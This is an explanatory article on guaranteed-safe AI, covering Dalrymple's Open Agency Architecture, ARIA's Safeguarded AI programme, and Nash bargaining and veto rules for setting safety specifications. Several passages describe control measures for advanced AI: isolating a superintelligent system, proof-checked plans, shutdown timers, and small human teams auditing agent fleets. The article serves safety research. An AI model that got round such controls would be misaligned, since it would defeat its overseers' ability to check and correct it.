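# Direct representation of every human in guaranteed-safe AI bargaining proposals

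## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and why does it need a bargain?

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach in which developers deploy a system only with a checkable proof that it meets a stated standard of safety. Developers currently rely mainly on testing. They put questions to a model, invite skilled users to provoke it into misbehaving, and release it if the results look good enough. Tests can reveal faults, but passing them gives little assurance about situations nobody tried. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to show, in numbers, how rarely their designs will fail. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that the most capable AI systems should meet standards at least as strict, and named this family of methods.

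A proof of safety needs a definition of safety, and people disagree about the definition. In December 2022, David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) proposed a way to handle this disagreement. Stakeholders would state their goals in a formal language, and software would work out a bargain among them. Dalrymple called the design the Open Agency Architecture (OAA).

### A model, a specification and a verifier

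Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the world behaves and responds to the AI system. The safety specification states which courses of events are acceptable, and with what probability. The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The strongest form of this guarantee is a formal proof.

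An electricity grid makes a convenient example, and Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, uses it too. Suppose an operator wants an AI controller for a regional grid, and wants the yearly chance of a blackout to stay below 1 in 10,000, a ceiling that Dalrymple cites for dangerous failures in nuclear plants. The world model describes the lines, power stations, batteries, weather and demand. Some things in it have no known probability, such as how people will charge their cars in a heatwave, so the engineers list the possible behaviours and keep a whole set of models instead of one. The specification is then a single line:

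P(blackout within a year) ≤ 1/10,000, under every model in the set.

An AI system proposes a controller with a proof that the controller satisfies this line. A separate program checks the proof. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people, so nobody has to understand the controller, or even the proof. Once the controller is running, operators watch for signs that the real grid no longer matches the model.

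They have good reason to watch, because the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an ε of one in a million, that bound is about 99.13 per cent over a year of 8,760 hours. The risk of failure could therefore be as high as 0.87 per cent, about 87 times the blackout risk that the operator meant to allow.

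Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That seems right. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This second argument is less reassuring, since such an AI might plan with a model that no human could audit.

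### What the proof takes as given

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an input to the proof. Mathematics can establish that the controller stays within that limit, but not that the limit is right. Safety margins cost money, and the body that runs Britain's grid spends over £3 billion a year on keeping supply and demand in balance. A family with a relative on a home ventilator might pay more for a limit of 1 in 100,000, while a bakery with large electric ovens might accept 1 in 1,000 for a smaller bill. A limit on the number of blackouts also does not determine which district loses power first.

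"Harm" is harder to define precisely than "blackout". Dalrymple and colleagues call it a vague predicate, meaning that people will dispute whether some cases count as harm. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), offers one way to make it precise. Its specification puts an upper limit on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. This definition is workable, but it is also a moral position, because an AI that does nothing to stop a preventable disaster does not violate it.

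In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the specification encodes society's risk criteria, ideally reached by collective deliberation. Other industries express such criteria as a societal risk curve, which plots how often accidents may happen against how many people they kill, but someone still has to decide where the curve lies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has never agreed on a tolerance for AI risk, and that developers have taken advantage of this lack of agreement to adopt the vocabulary of safety engineering while measuring themselves against thresholds nobody can verify.

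Better proofs make this problem more pressing. A method that reliably makes AI obey any specification will also make it obey a bad one, and Dalrymple's programme document identifies a substantial risk that specifications may not reflect everyone they affect. More discussion may narrow people's differences but is unlikely to remove them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes human disagreement over how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and calls for research on balancing the competing preferences. A bargain is one way to balance them, since the parties can accept a common course of action while still disagreeing about what is good.

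### The Open Agency Architecture, step by step

The fullest plan for such a bargain is still the original one, in davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The term "open agency" comes from Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which argues against handing large tasks to a single AI agent that plans and acts on its own. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise them and others carry them out, with people making choices between these stages.

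A system first helps the human representatives agree on an agenda of principles and outcomes that are open to negotiation. AI services called modellers then draft the world model from scientific data, and people review the drafts much as programmers review one another's code. Some modellers look for problems in the model by generating sequences of events that it allows but that would astonish a human reader. Software tracks every edit, who approved it, and which disagreements the reviewers have agreed to leave unresolved.

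Similarly, AI services called elicitors help people put their wishes into the formal language of the world model. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a plain-language account by Kolly and Segerie from April 2023 that Dalrymple proofread, gives as examples the wishes that the system not injure people or raise their probability of dying. Here too, some of the services act as critics. They describe a future that meets every wish a person has stated but that the person would detest, which shows the person what they left out.

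The OAA then searches for policies, which are rules by which an AI system chooses its actions. It does this inside the world model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Different runs give different weights to the wishes, so the search produces a menu of policies. Meanwhile, a verified simulator looks for ways each policy could go wrong. It divides the possibilities into regions and discards a region only after proving that the worst case lies elsewhere. Good guesses from an AI can speed this up without affecting whether the answer is correct.

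Then the bargaining solver calculates how good each policy would be for each stakeholder and selects a policy. The selection may involve a lottery, using random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify. The stakeholders review reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide by weighted majority whether to go ahead, unless a weighted majority prefers another procedure.

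The deployed policy works at a high level and passes concrete tasks to narrower, short-lived policies. All of these policies have time limits, but it is less clear how long the top-level one should run. The 2022 post mentions some number of decades, while Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. This difference matters a lot for the bargain, because a party that dislikes the outcome can wait out a week far more easily than decades.

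### A stopgap

Dalrymple wanted the OAA to "ethically end the acute risk period", the years when someone might build an AI that nobody can control. The system would hold off catastrophe while philosophers and scientists worked on the harder question of what AI should ultimately pursue. Its target is a formal property that limits the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. In the discussion under the post, Dalrymple explicitly declines to aim for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

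Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy for why so little might be enough. One can protect a person's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Dalrymple hoped to write most of the specification this way, as boundaries that the AI must not cross. Such a system would do much less than people might wish. Dalrymple said it could probably protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary of the body.

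The plan needs a bargain even though the specification is so modest, because many policies could meet the same safety standard and still treat people very differently, and because the system has to do something large enough to end the danger. Kolly and Segerie expect the stakeholders' wishes to conflict most of the time. They criticize the plan for, among other things, using a political bargain where it should have a technical account of the right goals, and for not settling who the stakeholders are, how much weight each gets and how to measure their gains.

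In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the post as largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a £3.4 million call for proposals, still asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to deal with "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals and risk tolerance. The programme has since narrowed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving faster than expected. The current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), prioritises verification tools and cybersecurity and describes timely international agreement on the original scheme as less likely. It still lists bargaining solutions among its research aims, now for cases where information about people's preferences is incomplete. ARIA money also supported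 *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), a paper on collective consent.

### Bargaining between two people

The theory behind the solver goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Suppose only two people use the grid: Ruth, whose husband depends on a ventilator at home, and Colin, who owns the bakery. Each rates the possible controllers by utility, a number for how good that person considers an outcome, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. If Ruth gives a controller 70, she is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of her best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of her worst.

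| Option | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement: the present controls stay | 40 | 40 |
| A: large reserves | 95 | 45 |
| B: thin reserves | 45 | 80 |
| C: moderate reserves, batteries for patients | 70 | 65 |
| D: moderate reserves, poor forecasting | 60 | 55 |
| E: the largest possible reserves | 100 | 30 |

The top row is the baseline, the outcome each person gets if the talks fail. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. E fails that test because Colin would do better to walk away. The other four pass, but there is no reason to choose D when both people prefer C. That leaves A, B and C, and switching from one of these to another makes one person better off and the other worse off.

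A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing at this point. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) describes a rule that takes the set of utility pairs that agreements can produce, along with a point for the status quo, and returns one pair from the set. If the rule is to pick the largest sum of gains over the baseline, the choice depends on the scale each person uses. This rule selects A, with 55 for Ruth and 5 for Colin. If Colin used a scale from 0 to 200 instead, his wishes would be the same, but his gains would double and the largest sum would belong to B. Nash's solution multiplies the gains and selects C on either scale.

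Lotteries give the parties more options. If C did not exist, Ruth and Colin could toss a coin between A and B, which would give them expected utilities of 70 and 62.5, a solid gain for both. To run such lotteries, the OAA's solver needs a trustworthy source of random numbers. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) applies the same idea to AI deployment. Sending 90 per cent of the traffic to a capable but risky model and 10 per cent to a very robust one may satisfy every party's risk limits.

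The baseline matters as much as the rule. Suppose Ruth already has a priority connection, so she would be at 65 if the talks failed. B is now a loss for her, and C is a gain of only 5. The product of the gains is larger for A (150) than for C (125), so her better fallback has moved the outcome in her favor. With advanced AI, people disagree about how good the fallback is. Dalrymple argues that joining the OAA would leave everyone better off than the status quo of racing to build AI. That argument will more easily persuade those who expect the race to end in catastrophe than those who expect to win it.

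Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, bargain with equal skill and know each other's preferences in full. The OAA would try to meet the first two conditions by machine. Elicitors would help people work out what they want, and a formula would give the better haggler no advantage. The OAA could not guarantee the third condition, because the solver would have only what people had told the elicitors, and Ruth would benefit from saying that she has a priority connection even if she doesn't.

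## Do these proposals really represent every person directly?

None of the published texts, from the OAA post of 2022 to ARIA's current thesis, gives every living person a separate place in the bargain. Dalrymple wrote more than once that he wanted the outcome to be good for everyone. But when he described who would state preferences and who would approve the result, he wrote about stakeholders, and the ones he named were engineers, governments, citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. He left open whether each individual would be represented directly, and so far ARIA has too.

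### Protection, preferences and votes

A bargain can protect a person, take in that person's preferences, or give that person a vote on the result. If the specification for the grid limits any power cut at a patient's home to one minute, it protects Ruth's husband, who depends on the ventilator, even if nobody asks him anything. He also supplies preferences if an elicitor interviews him and the solver calculates his utility for each controller. He has a vote if he sits on a panel that must approve the controller before the operator switches it on. Many people have one of these roles without the others. Food safety law protects small children, who have no say in it, and anybody can answer a government consultation without gaining power over the decision.

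However, the bargain itself protects only people whose preferences are included in it, because the test for a Pareto improvement covers only the parties whose utilities the solver has. Suppose controller C, which won Ruth and Colin's bargain, also cuts off a neighbouring street first in a shortage, and the utility of Amira, who lives there, falls from 40 to 20. C still wins and counts as a Pareto improvement if only Ruth and Colin are parties, but it fails the test if Amira is one too. A scheme that promises gains for everyone therefore has to make everyone a party, or have someone estimate the gains of the people it leaves out. Otherwise, the people left out have only the protection that the specification guarantees them.

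### What Dalrymple wrote in 2022 and 2023

In the OAA post, davidad relied mostly on the specification to protect outsiders, by guaranteeing everyone a minimum of resources whether or not they took part. He described the people in the other two roles only loosely. Elicitors would take goals from "human stakeholders", "human representatives" would agree on what was open to negotiation, and a "founding coalition" might set the time limit for the top-level policy. He didn't say whom the representatives would represent. He also hoped that the method would be ready soon enough to offer a strong Pareto improvement to "an implementation-adequate coalition", presumably a group powerful enough to carry out the plan. If a few governments and companies control the necessary computers, they are the ones the plan must benefit.

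A weighted majority of the stakeholders then decides whether to deploy the policy. Suppose five governments hold weights of 35, 20, 20, 15 and 10. The first two together hold 55 per cent, so they can deploy the policy even if the other three object. The objectors have some protection because the solver has counted their gains, but citizens of all five countries have only as much influence as their governments allow them. The same procedure could in principle run with eight billion stakeholders of equal weight, and nothing in the post rules this out, but there is little sign that davidad had it in mind. He expected the stakeholders to review the world model edit by edit, which sounds more like the work of a large committee than of the world's whole population.

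Dalrymple acknowledged the gap a few months later, in an annex he largely wrote for Kolly and Segerie's account. He wrote that anyone who imposed the OAA would have to settle "who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders", and he suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. Both are small bodies that represent a much larger public, and "high-bargaining-power" implies that other stakeholders would have less power. Kolly and Segerie's list of candidates includes countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and people from the future, but not individuals.

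The timetable in the annex also starts with institutions. Dalrymple wanted AI companies to commit to the OAA in late 2024 or 2025, and by 2028 at the latest, with an international consortium following by 2029. He compared the consortium to the Apollo programme and the International Space Station, with many companies and countries contributing. The bargaining mechanism had to be ready by the time the companies committed, and he expected it to be "a bit like the S-process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, uses to divide money among applicants. A few advisers, rather than the people affected by the grants, estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation, and software combines their estimates into a set of grants.

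The boldest promise appears in Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* from August 2023, which covers thirteen problems and how he hoped to solve them. The thirteenth is an ethical duty to make any plan for ending the danger from uncontrolled AI "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He wanted the plan to meet this standard both by people's own judgment and from a "depersonalized well-being perspective", which presumably means considering how well lives go without regard to whose they are. The words "as close as possible" allow for some people to end up worse off.

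He also gave a practical reason for the duty: the stakeholders, "including engineers and governments", need to feel good about the work and to cooperate without hiding their goals. His bargaining solution, a version of Nash's, accepts specifications "from all stakeholders". He doesn't explain whether the stakeholders who bargain are the same people as the citizens who benefit. His examples make it unlikely that "all stakeholders" means everyone with something at stake, which would include every citizen.

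The ninth problem on the same list seems to contradict the idea of direct representation: "Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligence values handshake." A values handshake is a hypothetical deal in which AI systems with different goals agree to pursue a mixture of those goals instead of fighting. People could hardly join on equal terms because they can't check such a system's reasoning or prove what they themselves will do. Dalrymple proposes avoiding the handshake. Operators would keep the superintelligent system isolated and take out only plans for limited tasks, with proofs that the plans respect people's boundaries. This wouldn't require the AI to value human beings for their own sake.

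This is compatible with the thirteenth problem, in which people bargain with each other over what to ask of the AI. But it limits their influence to the start. According to a reply under the list, arguments about what is good belong before or during the drafting of the specification, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than humans. Anyone the process misses then has to wait for the next round. Dalrymple planned for further rounds by giving the system a shutdown timer, so that stakeholders could change course periodically, provided the specification had kept "most humans" physically and mentally intact. He also expected international negotiation over the project's objectives, without a world government, which again suggests that states would take part.

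The table sets these texts beside ARIA's later ones.

| Text | Whom it aims to protect or benefit | Who supplies preferences | Who approves the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad, December 2022 | Everyone, through a minimum of resources | Stakeholders, with "human representatives" setting the agenda | Stakeholders, by weighted majority or a method they prefer to it |
| Dalrymple's annex to Kolly and Segerie, April 2023 | Everyone, compared with a race to build AI | Multiple stakeholders, perhaps citizens' assemblies or elected representatives | Not specified |
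| *A list of core AI safety problems*, August 2023 | All citizens, as nearly as possible | All stakeholders, including engineers and governments | Not specified, apart from international agreement on objectives |
| Dalrymple's ARIA thesis, 2024 | Anyone the AI might harm | Diverse groups of stakeholders | Diverse groups of stakeholders |
| ARIA's call for proposals, October 2024 | Humanity at large | The public, through representative input | Representative processes, still to be designed |
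| Ammann's thesis, May 2026 | Humanity at large | Diverse groups of stakeholders | Not specified |

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) define "stakeholders" more explicitly in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, as all affected actors, which can include the public at large. They ask for public input at every stage of an AI system's development, starting with whether anyone should build it at all. In the OAA, a founding coalition would presumably have answered that question before most people heard of it. Even under Bachmann and colleagues' definition, people need not take part directly. They accept that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators may represent the public where the questions are too technical, and that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages. They want a democratic process to set those weights, such as a deliberative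 council with expert advisers.

### The question moves to ARIA

When Dalrymple turned the plan into a public research programme, his ARIA thesis included a separately funded strand called sociotechnical integration (technical area 1.4, or TA1.4), meant to reduce the risk that specifications would overlook some of the people they affect. Its researchers would suggest bargaining solutions, design procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with any new deployment, release or publication, and develop ways for diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks. This was the closest the programme came to giving stakeholders all three roles. For the organisation that would build the AI components, however, Dalrymple wanted a diverse board to govern releases, with the sole mission of ensuring that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. Such a board could serve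 the public well, though few members of the public would sit on it.

The thesis also has a small mathematical model of why anyone would cooperate, but it doesn't include individuals. Its two "strategic players" each choose between mainstream AI development and a slower, safe design. An accident is worth 0 to both. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be well behaved is worth 1. In Dalrymple's worked example, the safe route takes ten years, during which the safe systems yield about 17 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. After discounting, the safe route is worth about 0.66 if no accident happens.

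The model assumes that if the winner of the race uses a safe design, the loser gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets. Dalrymple justifies this by saying that such a design would be multilateral. With a prize of 0.66, the two payoffs would then differ by less than 0.01, so neither player would have much reason to rush. Because the model assumes this fairness, it can't show that the bargain would be this fair. The assumption also covers only fairness between the two players. If each player is a state, the loser could share its 99 per cent among very few of its people.

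ARIA's call for proposals followed in October 2024, offering £3.4 million of the programme's £59 million to up to six teams over eighteen months. ARIA asked for "public, representative input" into the technology. Whether "representative" means elected or statistically typical, some people would represent the others.

The call listed two technical tasks under bargaining solutions. The first was to combine "reach-avoid" specifications, which define the states a system must reach and those it must avoid on the way. Ruth might require that patients' homes get power back within a minute and never lose it twice in a day. Colin might require that his ovens be hot by four in the morning and that his monthly bill never pass £2,000. An aggregation method has to turn both specifications into a single score for every possible course of events, including those in which one specification must be sacrificed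 for the other. The second task was to find, in a reasonable number of steps, the policy that carries out the bargain, since calculating every possible compromise would take too long.

Besides bargaining, ARIA's call covered tools for public deliberation, ways to find out what risk curves society would accept, rules to make AI developers take the public into account, and ideas for sharing the economic gains, such as insurance for particular occupations. A person might care more about sharing in those gains than about having any say in the specification.

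### Six teams

ARIA funded six teams, and their subjects show how many different things "stakeholder input" can mean. Two of the projects deal most directly with how people's wishes get into a specification. Markus Brill, then at the University of Warwick, leads *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*, which applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that come out of public deliberation.

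Four of the projects could make a bargain more legitimate or easier to trust, but judging by their titles, none sets out to collect or combine individual preferences. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI studies AI that follows the law, which ordinary people would influence mainly through legislatures and courts. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations works on the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are building a research field around better formal models of society. A team from the University of Birmingham and CISPA, a German security research centre, works on verifying an AI system's safety while preserving privacy.

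The most relevant results here come from Brill's project. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (November 2026) examines how developers already combine people's preferences. Two of its contributors had support from the project. It treats two methods of training a language model on people's comparisons between answers, direct preference optimisation and Nash learning from human feedback, as voting rules that pick by lottery and whose result depends on a reference, the model from which training starts. This view is useful because someone who compares two chatbot answers for a developer is contributing to a collective choice, usually without knowing the rule. ARIA also supported *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, the work on splitting traffic between models within every party's risk limits.

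### A veto for minorities

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, by Brill and five colleagues, gives the fullest result. They ask which options a society should permit, and leave the choice among the permitted ones to a later step. In one example, an operator decides which actions an automated energy grid may take without human approval. Each voter gives every option a utility and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The output is a list of permitted options, which may be empty or include every option.

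The researchers give three reasons to rule out an option: it has too little support, a minority objects to it so strongly that permitting it would be unfair to them, or a clearly better option exists, such as one that everybody accepts. A simple approval threshold addresses the first reason but not the second. Suppose that 25 of 100 people have a relative on a ventilator. If the other 75 accept a controller that cuts off patients first, it passes with 75 per cent approval.

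Their remedy for minorities adapts the proportional veto core, an older idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. Roughly, a group that makes up a quarter of the voters can veto the quarter of the options it likes least. More exactly, a group of s people out of n can block an option if none of them accepts it and they all prefer more than a share 1 − s/n of the options to it. For the 25 families that share is 75 per cent, so they can block a controller only if they all prefer at least eight of the ten to it. If they all rank the controllers in the same order, they can block the two they rank lowest.

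An equivalent form of the rule comes closer to direct representation than anything else in the ARIA programme's published work. Each voter gets the same small budget for removing options, and voters pool their budgets to remove what they jointly reject, without needing a delegate or a party. But the rule alone is too permissive, because scattered objectors rarely form a group that agrees. In the tests, it let through options that very few people accepted. The researchers therefore prefer a variant, the approval-weighted veto core, which measures the objectors' strength against the number of people who accept the option instead of the whole electorate. With 75 acceptors, the 25 families have a strength of 25/75, or a third, and can block the worst three controllers. The variant also excludes any option that more than half of the voters reject.

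With eight billion people, each person's equal budget would still be very small. If there were ten options, blocking even the worst one under the first rule would take more than a tenth of the voters, or over 800 million people. Under the variant, with everyone else in favour, it would take more than an eleventh, or about 727 million, which is close to the population of Europe. The number falls as options are added, and with 10,000 options about 800,000 people would be enough. A single person could veto something only if there were more options than people, or if the options formed a continuous range, in which case one person could rule out one eight-billionth of it.

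This gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list. Suppose the grid operator replaces the worst controller with five near-copies, which the 25 families find equally bad. Nine of the fourteen options are now better than each copy. That is 64 per cent, short of the 75 per cent the families need, so all five copies survive. In the OAA, the "human representatives" would agree on what is open to negotiation. A person with an equal veto but no say in that earlier stage could find the veto useless.

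The researchers tested their rules on five datasets. In 319 cases, annotators ranked four AI-written answers to ethical questions and could flag answers as unacceptable. Other cases came from election surveys, a survey of 301 people about who should receive a kidney, and the Moral Machine, an online experiment about the choices self-driving cars should make. The majority threshold permitted options that a minority could have blocked with less than the standard veto budget in 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. The first veto rule never did this, but it permitted at least one option without majority support in every election and every kidney case. The approval-weighted variant permitted neither kind of option in any case.

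These are good results for a rule that has to balance majorities and minorities, and the AI cases come close to decisions that developers face. But the tests are small next to the world's population, and the researchers assume that voters tell the truth. A group that understood the rule would have an obvious reason to have every member rank its least favourite option last. The method also only produces a list of permitted options, so somebody still has to choose from it, a job Dalrymple gave to the bargaining solver.

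### The pivot and the new thesis

ARIA had already changed the surrounding programme by the time these papers appeared. In November 2025, the agency dropped its plan for a machine-learning team and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's interview about the change, Dalrymple said that more likely than not he would have chosen none of the applicants anyway. He didn't mention stakeholders or bargaining.

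The stakeholder teams kept their contracts, partly by luck. The first version of the thesis placed their work in the machine-learning branch, which ARIA later cancelled. By then Dalrymple had moved the work out of that branch in the revised version, because he had come to see it as part of the scaffolding for every application. But the work still lost some of its intended users. The 2024 call had listed four kinds of useful output, and for two of them the example was the machine-learning effort: mathematical theories for training AI to verify safety, and decision procedures for that organisation to write into its bylaws. Other developers could adopt such procedures, but none of them has to.

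ARIA then turned the programme's applications towards cybersecurity. It said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Open availability also weakens the original bargain, because a coalition can bargain over how to use dangerous AI only to the extent that it controls that AI. If outsiders can download a comparable system, they can ignore the agreement even if it treats them fairly.

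ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported at the end of April that Dalrymple had also handed over the director's role to Nora Ammann, after almost three years. She had helped shape the programme from the start, and he stayed on as technical advisor, so the change doesn't look like a break with the original ideas.

Ammann's May 2026 thesis still includes stakeholder work, despite the turn to cybersecurity. Besides the bargaining solutions, she wants processes in which diverse groups deliberate over acceptable risks. Elicitors also remain a research aim, as tools to help stakeholders articulate and reflect on their goals and to express knowledge that is hard to put into words or spread across several parties.

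The 2024 thesis gave stakeholders go/no-go decisions over every deployment, release and publication, but the new one has no equivalent. Ammann instead asks which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge. A right to challenge a decision is valuable, but it applies after someone else has made the decision. The new thesis also describes everyday control differently, with "a small human team" steering and auditing a much larger fleet of AI agents.

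The standard for success has also changed. Dalrymple's standard in 2023 was whether citizens gain in their own judgment. Ammann wants specifications that are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This is more demanding than a survey, because people's first answers may rest on mistakes, but more modest than a promise of gains for all citizens. It is also easier to meet without asking everyone, since a careful study of a few hundred people or a good enough prediction might show what a public would endorse on reflection. A specification could therefore meet Ammann's standard even though many individuals never took part and some of them object to it.

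The stakeholder research may also have little bargaining to study. ARIA planned a second phase, worth £1 million, to study the programme's effects on society, and expected to invite proposals around late 2026. In December 2026 the only open call on ARIA's funding page was for cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration after the pivot was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Almost everyone who uses these systems wants the firewall to keep attackers out. Ammann still lists electricity grids and clinical trials among the possible applications, and these would give the solver real conflicts to settle.

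## How would a bargain among everyone choose a policy?

In the 2022 design, davidad required only that the bargaining solver pick a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would help one stakeholder without hurting another. Among eight billion people this rules out very little, since even a policy that served one person's wishes completely could qualify. In August 2023, he made a more specific proposal in *A list of core AI safety problems*, a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy".

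To apply this rule, the solver first works out what each person could expect if one person, drawn by lot, chose the policy for everyone. Nobody actually becomes dictator. The imaginary draw only supplies each person's baseline. The solver then looks for a policy, or a lottery over policies, that leaves everyone above the baseline and makes the product of their gains as large as possible. In symbols, it maximises

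Σᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ), where dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ uᵢ(xⱼ).

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, n is the number of people, and xⱼ is the policy that person j would choose as dictator. The policy with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product, and a sum over billions of people is easier to handle than a product.

### Where the product comes from

Nash derived the rule of multiplying people's gains from four conditions. The rule must never select an option if everyone prefers another one. If the parties' positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. Changing the units of someone's utility must not change which option the rule selects. If the rule selects an option from a list, it must still select that option after other options are removed. Economists call this last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives.

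Nash's proof was for two people, but the argument works for any number of people, n. We can rescale everyone's utility so that each person gains exactly 1 from the option with the largest product. No other option or lottery can then give a total gain above n, because shifting a little probability towards one that did would increase the product. A longer list containing every combination of gains that adds up to n or less is symmetric, so the rule must select the combination in which everyone gains 1. Deleting the added combinations brings back the original list, and by the last condition the choice stays the same.

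Garrabrant (2022) also concludes in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* that, after this rescaling, someone who wants the largest total utility and someone who wants the worst-off person to do as well as possible would pick the same option.

### Drawing a dictator by lot

Suppose Ruth, Colin and Amira are bargaining over an AI system far more powerful than a grid controller. Each rates a world without it at 0.

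| Option | Ruth | Colin | Amira |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| W | 6 | 6 | 6 |

As dictator, Ruth would choose X, Colin Y and Amira Z. Each person therefore has a one in three chance of getting 10 and a two in three chance of getting 1, so each baseline is (10 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4. W gives everyone a gain of 2, for a product of 8. X fails because it would put Colin and Amira 3 points below their baselines, and Y and Z fail in the same way. No lottery beats W either. The utilities add up to 18 under W and 12 under each of the other three policies, so no lottery can give a total gain above 6. Three gains that add up to 6 have their largest product when each is 2.

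If no one had thought of W, no lottery over X, Y and Z could have improved on the baseline for everyone, so the bargain would have returned the random draw.

In the discussion under the list, a reader objected that a dictator who wanted other people harmed could make their fallback terrible. Dalrymple replied that the imaginary dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with "no superintelligence". Suppose a fifth policy, V, is worth 12 to Ruth, −5 to Colin and 1 to Amira. If Ruth could dictate anything, she would choose V, and Colin's baseline would fall from 4 to 2. The restriction rules out V because Colin would be better off with no system, so his baseline stays at 4. Every permitted choice is at least as good for everyone as a world without superintelligence, so the baseline is too, provided people agree on what that world would be like.

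### Equal chances and honest answers

The random draw among favourites is attractive because it treats everyone equally and is hard to distort by adding bad options. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses the same mathematics to study how one person might act when torn between moral theories. One baseline it considers gives each party its worst available outcome. Anybody could shift that baseline by adding a terrible policy that no one would choose, but this wouldn't change the random draw.

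The deeper reason is that a lottery over dictators never rewards a false ranking. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered every scheme in which people rank the options and their rankings determine each option's chance of winning. He showed that the only schemes that never reward a false ranking are mixtures of schemes that ignore every ballot but one and schemes that restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and the scheme must also never select one that everybody ranks below another, only lotteries over dictators remain. The natural choice among these is the lottery that gives everyone the same chance.

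Gibbard called such schemes "grossly defective". In the example, the draw gives everyone an expected 4, while W would give everyone 6. He also proved that a scheme that gives people no reason to lie can avoid this kind of waste in every case only by making one fixed person the dictator. The theorem therefore supports Dalrymple's starting point but counts against the bargain built on it, because the step that raises everyone from 4 to 6 gives people a reason to lie.

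Gibbard's voters only ranked options, while the solver would collect numerical utilities, but a theorem by Hylland extends Gibbard's result to that case. *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a new proof of the theorem. Suppose Ruth reports that W is worth 4 to her instead of 6. She then seems to gain nothing from W, so the solver compensates her with a lottery that selects X with probability 2/15 and W with probability 13/15. Her true expected utility rises to about 6.5, while Colin's and Amira's fall to about 5.3.

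Dalrymple's restriction on the dictator gives people some incentive to lie even in the baseline, because the permitted choices now depend on what other people report. Ruth could falsely report that Y and Z would leave her at −1, worse off than with no system. Colin and Amira would then have to choose W as dictator, raising Ruth's baseline from 4 to about 7.3. The others' baselines would be about 4.3. On these reports, no lottery can improve on the baseline for anyone without hurting someone else, so the bargain selects the baseline, which is X with probability one third and W with probability two thirds. Ruth's true payoff is then about 7.3, at the expense of the other two.

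The baseline also depends on how the solver breaks ties, because a dictator might not care about a detail that matters greatly to people on another continent. Almost everyone would be indifferent to some details of a policy for the whole world. The solver could draw a second person to decide, then a third, but *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no way of extending random dictatorship to allow indifference keeps both efficiency and honesty, even under a much weaker standard of honesty.

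### Gains without a common scale

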